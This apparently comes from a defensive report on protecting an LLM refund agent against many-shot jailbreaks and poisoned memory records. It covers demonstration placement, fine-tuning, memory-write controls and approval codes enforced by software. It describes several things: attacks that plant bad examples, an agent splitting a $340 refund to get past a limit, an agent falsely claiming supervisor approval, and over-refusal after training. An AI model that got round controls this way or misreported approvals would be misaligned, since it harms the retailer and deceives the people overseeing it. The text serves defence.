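Where a protective example goes can matter more than how many there are. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, added one fixed exchange to the context, a harmful question followed by a clear refusal. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B with 32 harmful examples and moved the exchange around:

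| Position of the safe exchange | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% |
| After the user's request | 4.2% |

The same exchange lowered the log odds of harmful compliance by 0.2 at the start of the context and by 3.7 at the end. At the end, it reduced the attack's success rate from 10.2% to 4.5% in GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. With up to 256 harmful examples, the success rate stayed at about 4% or lower in all four models tested.

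One refusal shouldn't be able to outweigh 32 harmful examples if every example counts equally. Chen and colleagues explain the result by comparing examples to training. On their account, each harmful example moves the model's activations for the request a little further from the region associated with refusal, much as a step of harmful fine-tuning would. A refusal pushes back much harder, because safety training has taught the model to respond to many different harmful requests in a similar way. They write the total shift as

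ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

where Z(x) stands for the activations for request x. Their measurements support the part about harmful examples. With one harmful example, the activations lay among those for harmful prompts, and with 16 they lay among those for harmless prompts.

The part about the refusal is less convincing. These models process text from left to right, so an exchange placed after the request can't change the request's activations, only what the model computes afterward. A simpler explanation is that the latest text has the most influence, which would also explain why the harmful examples in Dai and Patel's experiment did the most damage when they came last.

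The unusual position might also have made the model stop answering the user's question. This is unlikely, since Llama's score on a set of ordinary maths problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8. The exchange added about 0.05 seconds per request, and the refusal rate on one set of harmless requests rose only from 9.0% to 9.2%.

Refusing a dangerous question is probably the wrong example for the refund agent, because asking for a refund isn't dangerous. The retailer could instead add a record of a colleague asking a supervisor about a $310 refund request. The agent also works in steps, so each new thought and tool result pushes the example further from the end of the context, and the software would have to move it back before every decision. Nobody appears to have tested this method on an agent with tools. Even if it worked as well as it did in chat, a 4% failure rate would mean 40 unapproved payments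 in 1,000 large refunds, or $13,600 at $340 each.

### Training the model

Training can protect the model itself, but only if the company using the model can train it. Chen and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B. MTSA uses reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations, and MUSE trains on preferred and rejected replies in such conversations. Against the same 32 harmful examples, MTSA reduced the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 28.0% after 5.5 hours of training, and MUSE reduced it to 25.0% after 4.2 hours.

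Both methods made the model somewhat worse at ordinary work. Its score on the maths problems fell from 78.1 to 74.8 after MTSA and to 75.8 after MUSE. MUSE also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 9.0% to 28.0%. A refund agent that became similarly overcautious might refer many $140 refund requests to a supervisor.

The comparison used only one number of harmful examples, so it can't show whether training lowered the model's prior for harmful compliance or reduced each example's effect. In the 2024 experiments on many-shot jailbreaking, training only raised the number of examples an attacker needed, which gives some reason for pessimism. A retailer that trains its agent should test it with six, forty and several hundred bad records.

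The retailer could also train the model as a refund agent, using cases in which it sees bad records and still asks for approval. But the model might learn to be careful only under the system prompt used in training. The persona that Berczi and colleagues tied to a tag and the insecure-code training that Marks and colleagues describe both suggest this could happen.

In both cases, the text around the training examples affected how widely the model applied what it had learned. By analogy, the retailer's agent might become less careful if someone rewrote its role line or used the same model to handle warranty claims. But both experiments taught models unwanted behaviour, and careful behaviour may spread differently.

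The retailer can reduce this risk by varying the role line during training, including some cases with no role, and holding back several role lines for testing. Training should also include requests that the agent ought to pay immediately. Results from OLMo's early training suggest that training only on friendly, successful service could backfire.

### Who may write to the agent's memory

A deployer can also keep bad examples out of the context. This matters because, when an agent stores its own work, one bad refund can lead to others through experience following.

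The agent should be able to propose a record but not save it. Separate software can save the record if it passes the strict check described earlier. Each record should show who created it and which case it came from, so that if one turns out to be bad, the retailer can find everything else from the same source. Only named employees should be able to edit skill files and policy documents, and a second person should approve each change.

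A waiting period for new records would stop a mistake from spreading before anyone notices it. If the agent could see new records only after a weekly review, it couldn't use an unapproved refund from Monday as a precedent on Tuesday. The agent would also take longer to learn from good cases.

The retailer can also store a plain summary of each case without the agent's original reasoning. Given Ye and colleagues' findings on familiar style, a bad summary might influence the agent less than a bad trace. But a good summary might also be less useful than a good trace, since the agents in Gupta and colleagues' experiments learned from full traces.

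These controls stop most bad records of known kinds, but the software can only check for problems the retailer has thought of. A rule about the $200 limit won't catch a record in which the agent skipped an identity check. The controls also don't cover text that never enters memory, such as a customer's email or an earlier mistake in the same conversation.

### Approval enforced by software

The most reliable protection is a payment tool that rejects any refund above $200 without a valid approval code. The supervisor's system should create the code, and each code should work only once, for one order and one amount. The agent can't invent a valid code, so the tool blocks unapproved refunds above $200 no matter how many bad records the agent's context contains.

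The refund limit has to cover every way an agent can compensate a customer. Otherwise, an agent could split a $340 refund into two payments of $170, or give the customer $340 in store credit. The software should add up everything the customer has received for an order, including credit, discounts and replacements. If the approval system is down, large refunds should wait until it is working again.

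The tool should also record each blocked attempt, along with the records in the agent's context at the time. In the earlier example, the retailer would see 40 blocked attempts instead of 40 unapproved payments. A sudden increase in blocked attempts could be the first sign that someone has planted a bad example. Without this log, the limit would hide the problem, and the agent's habits might cause damage where the software doesn't check.

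Enforced approval takes up supervisors' time and makes customers wait. It also depends on supervisors reading what they approve. The approval screen should show the order, the amount and the reason for the refund from the retailer's database, because a summary by the agent could leave out facts that count against the refund.

Each kind of protection misses some failures that another might catch:

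| What goes wrong | Role text, examples and training | Checks on stored records | Limit in the payment software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to pay $340 without approval | Make it less likely | Keep the case from becoming a precedent | Blocks the payment |
| The agent splits $340 into two payments | Help mainly if they cover this trick | Catch it if they add up payments | Blocks it if the limit covers the whole order |
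| The agent falsely tells the customer that a supervisor approved | Make it less likely | Catch it if they compare the message with the log | Has no effect |
| The agent sends a returns label without an identity check | Help mainly if they cover labels | Catch it only with a separate rule | Has no effect |
| The agent delays a proper $140 refund | Can make it more likely | Catch it only with a separate rule | Has no effect |
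| A supervisor approves a bad refund without reading it | Have little effect | Accept it as a good record | Lets the payment through |

The last failure is the hardest to detect, because the payment has a valid code and the stored record shows the agent following the rules. Someone other than the supervisor must compare a sample of approved refunds with the original orders to find such cases.
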